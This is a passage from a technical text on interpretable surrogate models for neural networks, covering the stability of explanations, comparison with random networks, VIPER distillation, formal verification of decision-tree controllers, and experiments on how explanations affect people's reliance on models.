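The braking trees with thresholds of 20 and 40 metres differ only when the gap is between those distances. Suppose 20% of inputs are in that range, and the network does not brake in 55% of them. The 40-metre tree is then wrong there on 11% of all inputs and the 20-metre tree on 9%, so $d$ is 0.02 and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.2. With a tolerance of 5%, the engineer needs about 2,700 inputs to choose the 20-metre tree reliably. If the network does not brake in 50.5% of the cases in that range, $d$ falls to 0.002 and the engineer needs about 270,000 inputs.

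Zhou, Xu and Hooker used a random forest as the target and refitted each type of surrogate 100 times. The table shows how often the most common structure appeared with 1,000 inputs and with as many as the method required, up to 100,000.

| Surrogate | Breast X-rays, before | Breast X-rays, after | Cell measurements, before | Cell measurements, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 44% | 100% | 11% | 94% |
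| Rule list | 21% | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Formula | 66% | 83% | 48% | 95% |

The rule lists for breast X-rays show why an engineer should not simply refit on small samples and keep the most frequent answer. With 1,000 inputs, the first rule in the most common list was about an ill-defined margin in a patient aged 60 or over. With more inputs, that list appeared in 1% of refits, and a list whose first rule was about an irregular shape appeared in 94%.

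These percentages also use a looser standard than the earlier counts, because two trees have the same structure if they use the same features, even if their thresholds differ. The 11-, 20- and 40-metre braking trees would count as one structure that recurs every time. All the trees in the table had at most three levels of splits, but with seven levels on the cell measurements, the method added no visible stability because too many candidates performed almost equally well.

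Attributions can be just as unstable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs of SHAP, a widely used method that scores each feature by its average effect when added to different combinations of the others. SHAP fills in the missing features from a sample of other records, in this case 100 at a time. For one neural network that predicts credit problems, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs on the same applicant. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

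Whether an explanation appears stable also depends on how stability is measured. Hwang and colleagues compared the changes between runs with those from random models of disagreement. Almost no pair of runs differed by more than the random baseline when they compared the sizes of the scores, but 49% of pairs for that credit network did when they compared which features were in the top three. Tiny changes reorder features with similar scores, and people usually look at the order.

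A stable explanation can still be wrong. Hwang and colleagues also summarised the background records as a few clusters, which made SHAP's results much more consistent. But for a decision tree trained on the same credit data, the top three features differed from those of a full-data reference by more than the baseline in 89% of comparisons when using clusters, compared with 6% when using ordinary random samples.

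Surrogates for image networks vary less in one recent example. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) imitate an image network's decision about one class with a scorecard that gives points when regions such as wheels or windows cover enough of the picture. They first learn the regions with a more flexible surrogate, which they trained three times with different random seeds. Its average fidelity was 99.2% for beagles and 98.9% for school buses. The overlap between two versions' regions in favour of the class, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was 0.55 for beagles and 0.75 for school buses, against about 0.16 by chance. The versions therefore agree on much of the evidence, but a user shown a single beagle map could not tell which parts would reappear if the surrogate were retrained.

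### Explanations as estimates

More queries can decide between two explanations only if those queries can distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) builds a general framework around this problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the many tests it ran.

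The framework treats an explanation as a surrogate that a method estimates from data. Three choices define the task: the questions the surrogate must answer, the forms it may take and the measure of error. The best explanation $e$ has the lowest average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\bigl(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is how often each question $q$ comes up, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the surrogate's answer, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. A question can be about the output for some input or the effect of changing an internal value. The task is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest error. If the questions are the eight braking states and the permitted explanations are single splits on the gap, the task is not identifiable, because three thresholds tie for the lowest error.

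*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail, all of which can occur with the braking network:

- **Estimation error.** The explanation depends on the sample or the random seed, as when one extra state moves the threshold from 11 to 40 metres. More queries reduce this error.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best permitted explanation fits poorly. No single split on the gap matches more than six states, however many times the engineer refits it.
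- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the earlier log where every car is closing at 10 metres per second, a million more states would not separate "gap under 20 metres" from "time gap under 2 seconds".
- **A mismatch between the measurement and the claim.** The engineer measures how well the outputs match, then reports that the network contains a distance threshold.

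Preferring the simplest explanation does not always resolve a tie. *The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network with two internal values, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output that is 1 if either value is 1. "The output comes through A" and "the output comes through B" are equally simple and fit the network's ordinary behaviour equally well. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the B explanation fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the A explanation in the same way, leaving the explanation that uses both. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, so an engineer facing a tie should look for inputs or interventions on which the candidates disagree.

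### Comparison with random networks

*The Dead Salmons* also recommends running the whole explanation method on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If $B$ is the number of random networks, and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual 5% standard.

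Some apparently strong findings about BERT failed the test. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reset versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. Much of the information was already in the representations of the individual words, and random layers did not destroy it. The earlier results on flexible mappings between causal models and random networks raise the same concern.

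A surrogate fitted to inputs and outputs can have high fidelity to a random network without being wrong, because a tree may accurately describe how that network behaves. It is more useful to check how often the reason given for the trained network also appears in surrogates for random networks. Suppose the tree for the trained braking network splits first on the gap, and so do the trees for 15 of 20 random networks. Then $\hat{p}$ is 16/21, or 0.76, and the gap's position in the tree is no evidence that training taught the network to rely on it. That position may reflect the range of the inputs or how the tree-growing program chooses splits.

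### A procedure for checking stability

An engineer can combine these checks as follows:

1. **Write down the task first.** State the inputs, the permitted forms, the size limit and the error measure before seeing any explanation.
2. **Refit the surrogate about 100 times** with new seeds and new samples, keeping the network fixed. Retraining the network as well answers a different question, namely whether similar networks would have the same explanation.
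3. **Record the reason for each output.** Include the features, the thresholds and the direction of each effect, since a count of features alone would hide the difference between 11 and 40 metres.
4. **Report how often each reason recurs.** Even a reason that appears in all 100 refits could be absent from up to 3% of further ones, by the earlier calculation for tests without a failure.
5. **Try to separate the rivals** by running the network on inputs where they disagree. If they remain tied, report them all.
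6. **Repeat the fitting on random networks** and compare how often the same reasons appear.
7. **Withhold any reason that does not survive.** Set the required rate of recurrence in advance, and tell the user when no reason meets it.

Part of an explanation may be stable even when the whole is not. Zhou, Xu and Hooker ran a stabilised version of LIME 100 times on the breast X-ray data, and its list of five features was the same in only 55 runs. The top three features and their order never changed, so an engineer could report only those three.

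A reason can pass these checks and still be incomplete. A single-split tree refitted to the eight braking states would always support "the gap is short" and omit the closing speed, an omission that the earlier intervention test exposed.

### Whether several explanations are a problem

Burger found that equally faithful surrogates can rank features differently, but a critic might reply that each surrogate still predicts the model and that different explanations can all be useful. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025), in *Position*, give this view some support by arguing that explanations are statistics of complicated functions and that we should interpret them as we do other statistics. For example, the mean and the median of a set of incomes can both be informative even though they differ.

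This reply is right about explanations that answer different questions. For example, the direct and total effects of closing speed differ, and an engineer can report both. The mean and the median are also both correct, but the three braking thresholds are rival answers to one question, and at most one of them can be right at a given speed. Someone who only wants to predict the network's next output could use any of the trees or take a vote among them, but that won't work for someone who wants to act on the reason. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a refused loan applicant for whom one run of SHAP highlights the amount, the existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while another highlights savings, the current account and credit history, so the applicant would try to fix different things depending on the run.

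Zhou, Zhou and Hooker sensibly argue that a tree's reasons have to be reproducible if the tree is supposed to reveal something about another model. A tree that replaces the model doesn't have to meet this requirement, because its path is how the decision was made, even if chance helped to shape the tree.

### Who fits the surrogate

Refitting guards against chance results, but not against the effects of choices that stay the same in every refit. *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges that its framework does not prevent people from choosing a task that favours a particular explanation, and asks only that they report the choice. Disclosure alone is too weak in safety-critical uses, where the model's owner has an interest in the result and can use a surrogate to make a biased model look acceptable. Three safeguards make such misuse harder.

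An auditor who does not answer to the model's owner should choose the surrogate's form, size limit and error measure, and fit it from scratch. The auditor should publish the full range of surrogates that match the model about equally well, along with any the owner relies on. If the surrogates differ on whether a sensitive feature such as sex matters, the auditor should change that feature and rerun the model itself. This is necessary because a surrogate can omit a feature that affects the model's output. In the forests that predicted students' grades, gender affected the predictions even when the extracted tree left it out.

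The auditor needs to query the deployed version of the model, including any steps that prepare its inputs or adjust its outputs. To confirm that it is the same version, the auditor can rerun a random sample of past decisions from the operating records and compare the results. By the earlier calculation, 299 independent matches support a claim that the two versions differ on fewer than 1% of such cases. The auditor needs to repeat this check after every update.

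The auditor also needs enough queries to produce a reproducible explanation. At 500,000 inputs per split, a six-layer tree with 31 splits could require 15.5 million queries, so a limit of a few thousand could make this impossible. An auditor with a tight limit should fit a smaller tree or test a few specific claims directly.

The auditor should test the surrogate on cases the owner did not choose. The auditor should collect these from independent sources where possible, such as accident investigators or applicants who volunteer their records, and keep them from the owner until the surrogate is final. The cases should cover ordinary use, rare dangers and small groups of people, and the auditor should report fidelity for each. For a lender, the cases would include pairs of applications that differ in a single feature. For the braking network, they would cover the full range of closing speeds,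 with extra cases near the two-second limit, where a small error in the surrogate's threshold changes the decision.

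## Running the surrogate in the network's place

A surrogate that has proved faithful and stable may be able to make the decisions in the network's place. Its rules would then be the real reasons for its outputs rather than a description of another model's. Engineers have tried this most often in control, partly because a computer can prove properties of a decision tree that are hard to prove for a network.

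### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) made the best-known case against explaining one model with another. If a surrogate always agreed with the network, people could use it instead. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about the network in those cases. At 90% agreement, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and Rudin argues that people who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust the explanations or the network. Engineers also have two models to debug instead of one. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants them to build a readable model from the start.

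The first half of the argument assumes that the surrogate is readable. Some trees match a network exactly but have far too many branches for anyone to follow, so they would not help a reader even if they replaced the network. The argument is sound for a surrogate that is small enough to read and matches the network on every input.

A user can run both the surrogate and the network on the same case and discard the explanation if their outputs disagree. Errors are harder to catch when the outputs agree, because the two models may have reached them for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS may depend only on age and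 criminal history, which are correlated with race. Outsiders could not test this by changing the inputs and rerunning COMPAS, because it is proprietary.

Defenders of surrogates reply that an imperfect explanation can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that we rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. These are good reasons to use a surrogate to help a doctor predict how the network will respond to a change in the patient's data, but poor reasons for an engineer to certify the network with one, since the rare cases an idealisation leaves out may be the dangerous ones.

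*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) replies that some systems are already in use and the people who need explanations cannot rebuild them, so the only readable model they can have is a surrogate fitted afterwards.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

If a readable model were always as accurate as a network, there would be little reason to build the network. Rudin argues that it often is for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as age or income. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Readable models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. COMPAS predicts rearrest using more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age and past crimes do so equally well. The rules also leave less room for clerical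 mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one.

Vidal and Ferry give a general reason to expect such results. Prediction tasks often have many different models that are almost equally accurate, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Some of those models may be simple, though finding one can still take a lot of computation.

There is a gap on other tasks, though better features can sometimes close it. In the polynomial experiments of Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026), a decision tree scored about 24 percentage points below a neural network when both received only the coefficients. With a better feature, the tree almost matched the network.

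In control tasks, a tree can still perform worse than the network it was distilled from, even when it uses richer tests. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, distilled networks into trees of at most 64 nodes whose tests could compare two features. The trees matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari video games, but no tree of that size matched the network on Tennis or on two simulated walking robots. Since neither side's general claim holds everywhere, it is sensible to try a readable model first and compare it with the network on the task itself.

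### How VIPER builds a tree that can take control

A controller's mistakes affect the inputs it receives later. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the hypothetical braking network brakes as soon as the gap falls below 40 metres, so its driving records contain few states with a gap of 15 metres at that speed. A tree that brakes too late will reach such states, and if it was fitted only to the network's records, it will have had few examples of how to respond.

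Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed VIPER to deal with this. It distils a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error:

1. **Collect states.** Run the network in the first round and record the states it reaches. In every later round, run the latest tree instead.
2. **Label them.** Ask the network what it would do in each state, and add the answers to the data from earlier rounds.
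3. **Weight them.** Draw a new sample from all the data, choosing states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
4. **Refit.** Grow a new tree on this sample with the standard CART algorithm.
5. **Keep the best.** After a set number of rounds, test all the trees and return the one that performs best.

The weight of a state $s$ is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the network, and $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from following the network throughout. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action instead of following the network. Suppose a crash loses 100 points and needless braking loses 1. At a gap of 35 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, failing to brake leads to a crash, so the weight is 0 − (−100) = 100. At a gap of 50 metres and the same speed,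 the worst action is to brake needlessly, so the weight is 1. VIPER draws the first state 100 times as often as the second.

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example showing that agreement alone is a poor measure of how well a policy (a rule for choosing actions) performs. One policy agrees with the best policy in every state it visits except one but receives no reward, while another disagrees in every state except one and receives almost the maximum reward.

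On a version of Atari Pong that gives positions and speeds instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967 nodes. Kohler and colleagues later found no benefit from the weights on the original Atari game, possibly because their trees could compare two features in one test. Collecting states with the tree is therefore better supported than this weighting.

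### What the researchers proved about the trees

To prove that a tree is safe, Bastani and colleagues wrote the tree, the physics of the task and the opposite of the safety property as a set of formulas. They gave the formulas to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Any values it finds describe a situation in which the tree fails. If none exist, the property holds.

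Bastani and colleagues used this method on a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to return a bouncing ball. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because repeating the argument then covers a game of any length. The solver instead found that when the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle slightly fixed this, and in each case the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

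The table lists the four properties they verified, two of them for the cart-pole task described earlier.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | What they proved | Limits of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | Small changes to the input don't change the action | Five randomly chosen states |
| Toy Pong | 31, before repair | The paddle never misses | The ball has a minimum vertical speed |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays up | First 10 steps, with simplified physics |
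| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 | The pole settles upright | Starts very close to upright, with simplified physics |

The last proof concerns a new tree that Bastani and colleagues fitted to a classical controller, not the tree distilled from the network. They used the classical controller because it was stable in this sense, while neither the original network nor its distilled tree was.

For Atari Pong, checking the tree took under three seconds per state. Checking a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four of the same five states, and had not finished after an hour in the fifth. Tools for checking networks have improved since then, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that the problem is still NP-hard. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the size of the network. The most mature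 tools check only whether a network could choose a bad action in a given set of states. Proving that a series of actions never ends in an accident is much harder, because the proof has to include the physics.

### Larger trees and rougher control

Researchers have since applied the approach to several controllers at once. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the networks that guide five simulated drones into decision trees. The drones exchange messages while they search a grid for three targets. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and matched its network in 97.9% of test states. Trees of the same depth that used only the drone's raw observations as features matched in 78.2%.

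Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model of how the drones move and checked 18 properties with PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such models. The model met 16 of them, including all five safety limits. For example, the probability of any collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The model failed two performance requirements. The drones captured all three targets in time in 43.8% of runs, short of the required 50%, and they didn't divide up their roles as often as required.

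A surrogate can be simple enough to verify and still too large to explain an output. A computer can check a tree of 1,800 nodes, but people can only inspect parts of it. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting branches of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to possible collisions.

A tree that succeeds at the task may also control the machine more roughly than the network did. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a network that balances a pole into a tree at most seven levels deep. They added random disturbances to the network's actions while collecting data, so that the tree could learn how the network recovers. They also gave the tree a feature that combines the pole's angle with its rotation speed. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes.

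However, the tree switched the direction of the force rapidly, while the network applied force smoothly. Each leaf of a tree has one fixed output, so a small change in the pole's angle can flip the force from left to right, which could wear out the motor on a real machine. Al-Tamari and Kadour consider the motion safely bounded, but they report swings of about 0.5 radians and a failure limit of 0.209, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. By the earlier calculation for tests without a failure, 50 successes show only that the tree fails in fewer than about 6% of episodes.

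### Finding failures and repairing them

A surrogate with a high average score can still fail in rare cases. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to build three cart-pole trees, all with nearly perfect average scores, and tried to prove that the trees stay safe for 200 steps. The proof succeeded for all three trees over the first 10 steps, the length of the original proof, but for none over all 200. One tree failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so an ordinary test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding such a failure.

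VESPA uses the results of a failed proof to improve the tree:

1. **Verify.** Start with a box containing every permitted starting state and follow it forward step by step. If a tree brakes at gaps under 20 metres, for example, a box of gaps from 19 to 21 metres splits in two, and the physics moves each half according to its own action. Continue until a box leaves the safe region or the time limit arrives.
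2. **Trace back.** Reverse the recorded actions from each failure to find earlier states that lead to it.
3. **Retrain.** Start half of the new training episodes from those states and the rest from ordinary ones.
4. **Verify again.** Keep the new tree only if the proof reaches at least as far as before, or covers more of the starting states, depending on the task.

Because the boxes are slightly larger than the true sets of reachable states, the check can raise false alarms, but a verdict of "safe" is a proof. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop without the traced failures reached at least 85.2, so much of the improvement came from retraining and repeated checking. On a task where an underpowered car must drive out of a valley, VESPA produced a fully proved tree in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 without the traced failures.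 The cart-pole repairs lowered the average score from 496 to 423 out of 500.

The trees in these runs learned directly from rewards, not from a network, but VESPA can start from any tree with simple splits, including a distilled one. Repairing a distilled tree this way makes it a worse explanation of the network, because the repair changes the tree's behaviour but not the network's. The extra test that fixed the toy Pong tree also made it a worse explanation. A repaired tree is useful mainly as a controller.

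### A gearbox table

*Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who intend to run the surrogate from the start. The team, which included engineers from the car supplier Bosch, trained networks to choose gears in a simulated car. Car makers usually control gear changes with look-up tables, and their safety standard was not written with neural networks in mind. The team therefore planned to discard each network after distilling it.

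They ran one million combinations of vehicle speed, engine speed and pedal position through each network, fitted trees to the chosen gears and converted the trees to tables. If a tree uses $N_i$ thresholds for feature $i$, the table has

$$S = \prod_i (N_i + 1)$$

entries. One tree with three levels used two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

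| Controller | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Departures from the required speed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree with three levels | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing controller | 38.76 | 8 |

The tree kept only 27% of the network's improvement in fuel economy, although it followed the required speed better. Laflamme and colleagues chose it because it was the smallest tree that beat the existing controller. Other trees of that depth varied widely. Trees consistently matched their networks' fuel economy only when they had about nine levels or more, which would need much larger tables.

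The small table let people find a mistake. At vehicle speeds above about 40 kilometres per hour with light pressure on the pedal, the table selects gear 8 until the engine reaches 3,667 revolutions per minute, then drops to gear 5. An engineer would see that this makes no sense at high speed and could change the entry to 8. The network had stayed in gear 8 in this situation during the test, so the fault was in the copy. All the tests were run in simulation, and the score did not include passenger comfort, although passengers might dislike how often the new controller changes gear.

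### Why a proof about the tree may not cover the network

The six-leaf tree matches the braking network on all eight states in the earlier table. We can prove that the tree brakes whenever the gap is shrinking and below 10 metres, because every branch that covers those gaps ends in "brake". But this property does not hold for the network, which does not brake at a gap of 8 metres and a closing speed of 2 metres per second, the case that the tree failed in the earlier intervention test.

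The surrogate's failures don't reliably carry over to the network either. Bastani and colleagues found that the original toy Pong network handled the case where the tree failed, but they say they had no way of knowing whether the network failed in other cases.

High fidelity guarantees very little over a long run. Farooq and Iqbal derive a limit from the fact that two controllers behave identically until their first disagreement. If they disagree in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states, the chance of any disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$, so

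$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

where each $p$ is the probability of an accident. For the drones, $H$ is 200 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.021, so the limit is 0.003 + 4.2, or about 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so this limit is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To guarantee a collision risk under 1%, the trees would have to disagree with the networks in fewer than one state in about 28,600.

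They therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them, compared with 0.3% in the verified model, and the other safety figures they compared differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when drones were close to colliding, which helps to explain why the figures are so close. But the simulation is direct evidence that the networks' collision rate is under 1% in these conditions, and the proof about the trees adds little. The proof would matter more if the trees flew the drones. Even then, it would depend on the PRISM model, in which the behaviour of neighbouring drones is estimated from recorded flights.

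A proof about the surrogate tree applies to the deployed system only if the tree is the deployed system, or if someone has proved that the tree and the network give the same output for every relevant input.

### Converting a network exactly into a tree

For one common kind of network, an exact match is possible. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit calculates a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once we know which units are positive, the rest of the calculation is a linear formula. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, use this to build a tree directly from the network's weights:

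1. Test whether the first hidden unit's sum is positive, and make a branch for each answer.
2. Do the same for the other units, layer by layer. Skip any test whose answer is already certain from the earlier ones.
3. When every unit's state is known, compare the scores of the possible actions, adding more tests if the winner still depends on the input.
4. End each branch in a leaf that gives the winning action.

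Suppose the braking network has one hidden unit that calculates twice the closing speed minus the gap, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. This output is the score for braking. The score for not braking is always zero, and the network doesn't brake in a tie, so it brakes only when twice the closing speed exceeds the gap. The tree can apply exactly the same rule with one test, so an engineer would have no reason to keep the network.

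Larger networks produce far larger trees. With $n$ hidden units there are $2^n$ combinations of positive and zero units, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 units. Most of these are impossible when the network has few inputs. For one hidden layer and $d$ inputs, the number of combinations that can occur is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

Earlier methods of converting a network into a tree could produce trees that grow exponentially with the width of the network's layers. Chang and colleagues prove that their trees grow only polynomially, because their method skips impossible branches. Polynomial growth can still allow far more branches than anyone could read. With 100 units, a tree can have up to 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 branches for two inputs, and about 19 trillion for ten.

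Chang and colleagues verify the tree but keep running the network, which is valid because the two are equivalent. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network on the valley-driving task, and twice as fast on cart-pole. Rounding near the splits remains a small risk. König and colleagues found that it could make two trees with the same rules pass verification for slightly different numbers of steps.

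*Towards formal explainability* (2025), a doctoral thesis, also divides networks into linear regions and removes impossible paths, but does so to explain the networks. It derives smaller explanations from the full tree, such as the path to one output or a plot of the decision boundary as two inputs vary. These explanations describe the network's decisions faithfully, but even a short path can be hard to read because a single test may use a weighted combination of every input.

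### Choosing what to run

Deploying the surrogate is the best choice when it performs the task well enough, because its explanations are exact and proofs about it apply to the system in use. The engineer should judge it by its results on the real task rather than its fidelity to the network, and should check for side effects such as rapid switching. The engineer should also train a readable model directly on the true outcomes, since it may perform better than the distilled one. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the linear model trained on actual costs predicted them better than the one distilled from the network.

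Keeping the network and using a surrogate to explain its outputs makes sense when replacing the network would cause serious extra errors, or when the network is already in service and nobody can rebuild it. The surrogate's explanations then need all the checks described in earlier sections, and any safety proof must be about the network, not the surrogate.

Engineers can also combine the two models, for example by sending each case to whichever model suits it. Suppose a lender finds that 8,000 of 10,000 applications fall in leaves of the tree that agree with the network at least 99% of the time. If the tree decides those applications, at most about 80 decisions change, and 8,000 applicants get an exact reason. The network decides the other 2,000, which are probably the harder cases, so the applicants who most need a good explanation get the least reliable one. The lender also has to explain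 the routing, because a small change in an application could send it to the other model.

Another approach is shielding, in which the network acts unless a verified rule overrides it. Marzari and colleagues note that engineers have so far demonstrated shielding mainly on small problems. König and colleagues point out that the shield must be provably safe and stay in place for as long as the system runs.

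A simple shield for braking would brake if either model outputs a brake command. In the earlier driving log of 10,000 states, the network brakes in 200. The surrogate misses 80 of these and brakes in 98 others, so the combined system brakes in 298. If someone has proved that the surrogate brakes in time in certain situations, the combined system will do so too, whatever the network does. But it brakes needlessly 98 times, and a car that stops without cause may be hit from behind. Braking only when both models agree would avoid this, but it would miss 80 of the 200 near-collisions.

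## Testing whether explanations help the people who use them

When a surrogate explains the network instead of replacing it, its value depends on what people do with the explanation. Even a correct explanation can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a car with the invented braking network is closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second, on a slippery road where braking slows it by only 4 metres per second each second. The car needs 50 metres to lose its closing speed, since 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50. The network receives no information about the road surface, so it brakes only once the gap is under 2 seconds, which is 40 metres at this speed. At 50 metres, the display shows "time gap above 2 seconds, so no braking". This describes the network correctly, but the driver should brake anyway. A driver who is reassured by the message and leaves the braking to the network will hit the vehicle ahead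 at about 9 metres per second.

Explanations can also make people trust a system more whether or not it is right. Suppose a network is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, an operator accepts 85 of the right outputs and corrects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, making 91 good decisions. With explanations, the same operator accepts 88 of the right outputs but corrects only 3 of the wrong ones. The total is still 91, but missed errors rise from 4 to 7. This overreliance is most dangerous when the missed errors injure people.

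Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately produced such misplaced trust. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then fitted rules that imitated its outputs but mentioned only acceptable features, such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw these rules as when they saw the model itself. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way, because other features can carry the same information as race. Their bail model was a set of rules, not a neural network, but the proof does not depend on that.

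### What to measure

A trial should at least measure how well people predict what the network will do, how often they catch its errors, and how good and how fast their final decisions are. A good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the others.

To test prediction, researchers show people a new input, ask what the network will output and compare the guess with the real output. To test error-catching, they often ask for a decision before and after the advice. Two rates should be reported separately, since a simple agreement rate mixes them: how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice was right, and how often they keep their decision when they were right and the advice was wrong.

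For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$W = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's estimate and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. If a clinician first estimates that a pregnancy is 200 days along, the model estimates 220 and the clinician settles on 215, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) counts reliance as appropriate if the person relied on the model when it was closer to the truth than they were, or ignored it when it was further away. By this definition, the clinician's reliance was appropriate if the true age was 218 days and excessive if it was 203 days.

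Nicolson and colleagues also separate reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Questionnaires measure only trust.

### A visible formula and its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its output, and the model used either two features or eight. The two-feature formula was short:

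$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

Since the formula was the model, this explanation had perfect fidelity. Any harm it did came from how people used it.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. However, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

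The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 of which comes from the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they heard about the model. Seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. The researchers suspected that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some of the 800 participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The visible formula again made people worse at correcting the price when there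 was no warning, but it made no significant difference when there was one.

The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, so the effect may differ in size in a hospital or a cockpit. The experiments do suggest two easy precautions for anyone who displays a surrogate's rule: asking for the user's own judgement first, if there is time, and flagging unusual inputs separately.

### Clinicians and biased predictions

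In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised study in *JAMA* that tested explanations on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each reviewed short descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations were heatmaps that highlighted parts of the X-ray, not distilled surrogates.

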